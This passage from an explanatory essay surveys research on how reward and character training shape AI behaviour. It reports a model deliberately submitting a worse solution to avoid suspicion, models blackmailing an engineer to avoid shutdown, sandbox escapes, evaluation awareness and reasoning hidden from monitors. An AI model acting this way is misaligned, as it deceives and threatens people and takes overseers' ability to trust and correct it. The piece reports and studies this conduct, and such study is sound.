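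Other models show milder signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Researchers found that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks differently depending on how easy they are to cheat on. When they suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

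### Teaching the reasons

Developers may be able to use other methods to specify some of the goals that reward leaves open. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods tried at Anthropic after tests in 2025 showed models from many companies behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, where an AI working for a company learns from emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, some models blackmailed the engineer.

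The researchers considered whether rewards had taught Claude to do this and concluded that pretraining was mainly responsible. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover tool use. In an unfamiliar situation, Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and do what an AI in such a story would do. In a similar test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

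The researchers first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated scenarios, much like the tests, in which the AI always declined to misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also discussed its values and explained why it was declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

Examples much less similar to the tests worked even better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, so the AI never has to resist temptation itself. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations, the model did as well on the tests as it had with 85 million tokens of near copies of them, and it did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a further step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's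 written principles for Claude, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

Before training pretrained models to act as assistants, the researchers also trained them on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described only difficult conversations.

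None of these methods used a reward function. They changed what the model expected an AI to be like, and the change carried over to situations the training didn't include. This supports Millidge's and Barnett's view that a model trained on human text already has much of the knowledge needed for good values. It also supports their critics, since Sonnet 4 could presumably have explained what was wrong with blackmail before this training, but it needed further training to act on that knowledge.

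The model may still not have fully adopted the character. After training on the documents, it answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that scored 0% on the dilemmas.

Training directly on the test, by contrast, can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on near copies of the dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods aren't a substitute for good rewards, and they don't claim that advice and stories would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

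### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's models looked considerably better on some tests. In one, the company put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. Mythos 5, released five months earlier, did so in 39%. Mythos 5.2 is the more capable model, so greater capability didn't come with worse behavior in this test.

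There is also some evidence that fixes can carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

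Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is less encouraged, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues started with failures that public benchmarks already measure, so their agents could tell at once whether a method was working. Lindsey is concerned with unwanted behaviour, such as cyberattacks on real people and systems or attempts to cover up forbidden actions, in situations that no benchmark covers.

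In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had already raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, from "very low" to "low", because of similar incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

Good test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated conversations and scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. They found that it had in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In a UK AI Security Institute test described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

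cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction s of scenarios and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in 3.1% of scenarios overall, its rate in the others is

3.1% / (1 − s)

With s at 43%, that would be 5.4%, and with s at 96%, it would be 78%. These are worst cases, and the three figures come from different tests. A model may notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would, which Anthropic asks Claude to do in its principles. Suspicion could also make a model behave worse in tests than in real use, if it treats an obviously artificial scenario as a story in which nobody can get hurt.

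Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to find out, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The team therefore wants to monitor the model's internal activity directly.

### What heavier reinforcement learning could change

Silver and Sutton can cite the autumn's proofs as a sign that exact rewards can help a system go beyond human knowledge. But the models that found the proofs had all learned from human text first, so the proofs aren't evidence that reward would be enough by itself. They also don't help with goals that no checker can score.

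Byrnes can point to o3, which moved towards its grader as reinforcement learning continued, and to the model that went from cheating on tests to sabotage. The newest Claude models fit his view less well, because they do things that nobody has done before and yet most of their behaviour in tests isn't ruthless. He could answer that they still get most of their ability from imitation. But if he attributes every model's good behaviour to imitation and its bad behaviour to search, no language model could be evidence against his view. His view would be easier to test if he said in advance how much a model would have to learn from reward before he expected its character to give way.

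Evidence from language models supports one of Turner's claims and is mixed on another. What models learned from a reward depended heavily on their instructions, their earlier training and even the stories they had read. Turner also didn't expect reward to become an agent's main motive, but late versions of o3 came closer to that than his expectation would suggest, at least on coding tasks.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considers most current language models pretty well aligned and would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical person. He is still very worried about future models, and this combination of views fits the evidence here. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

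Current models' behaviour is a poor guide to that of future models partly because reward is becoming a larger part of training. A model that gets most of its habits from human text, with only small adjustments from reward, may behave well for reasons that weaken as the share of reward grows. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survive reinforcement learning, but they used a small model and tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, so the rewards encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. The o3 run, by contrast, included a great deal of training for ability and none for safety.

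A more telling experiment would combine the two. Researchers could give a model the documents, stories and ethical advice, then train it with reinforcement learning that rewards only results, in a run as long as o3's, and repeat the broken-promise test along the way. If the model kept its promises whatever it believed about the grader, the commenters who expect good character to survive would have their first strong evidence. If the gap widened as it did in o3, developers would know that reinforcement learning can weaken good character, and roughly how much training that takes.
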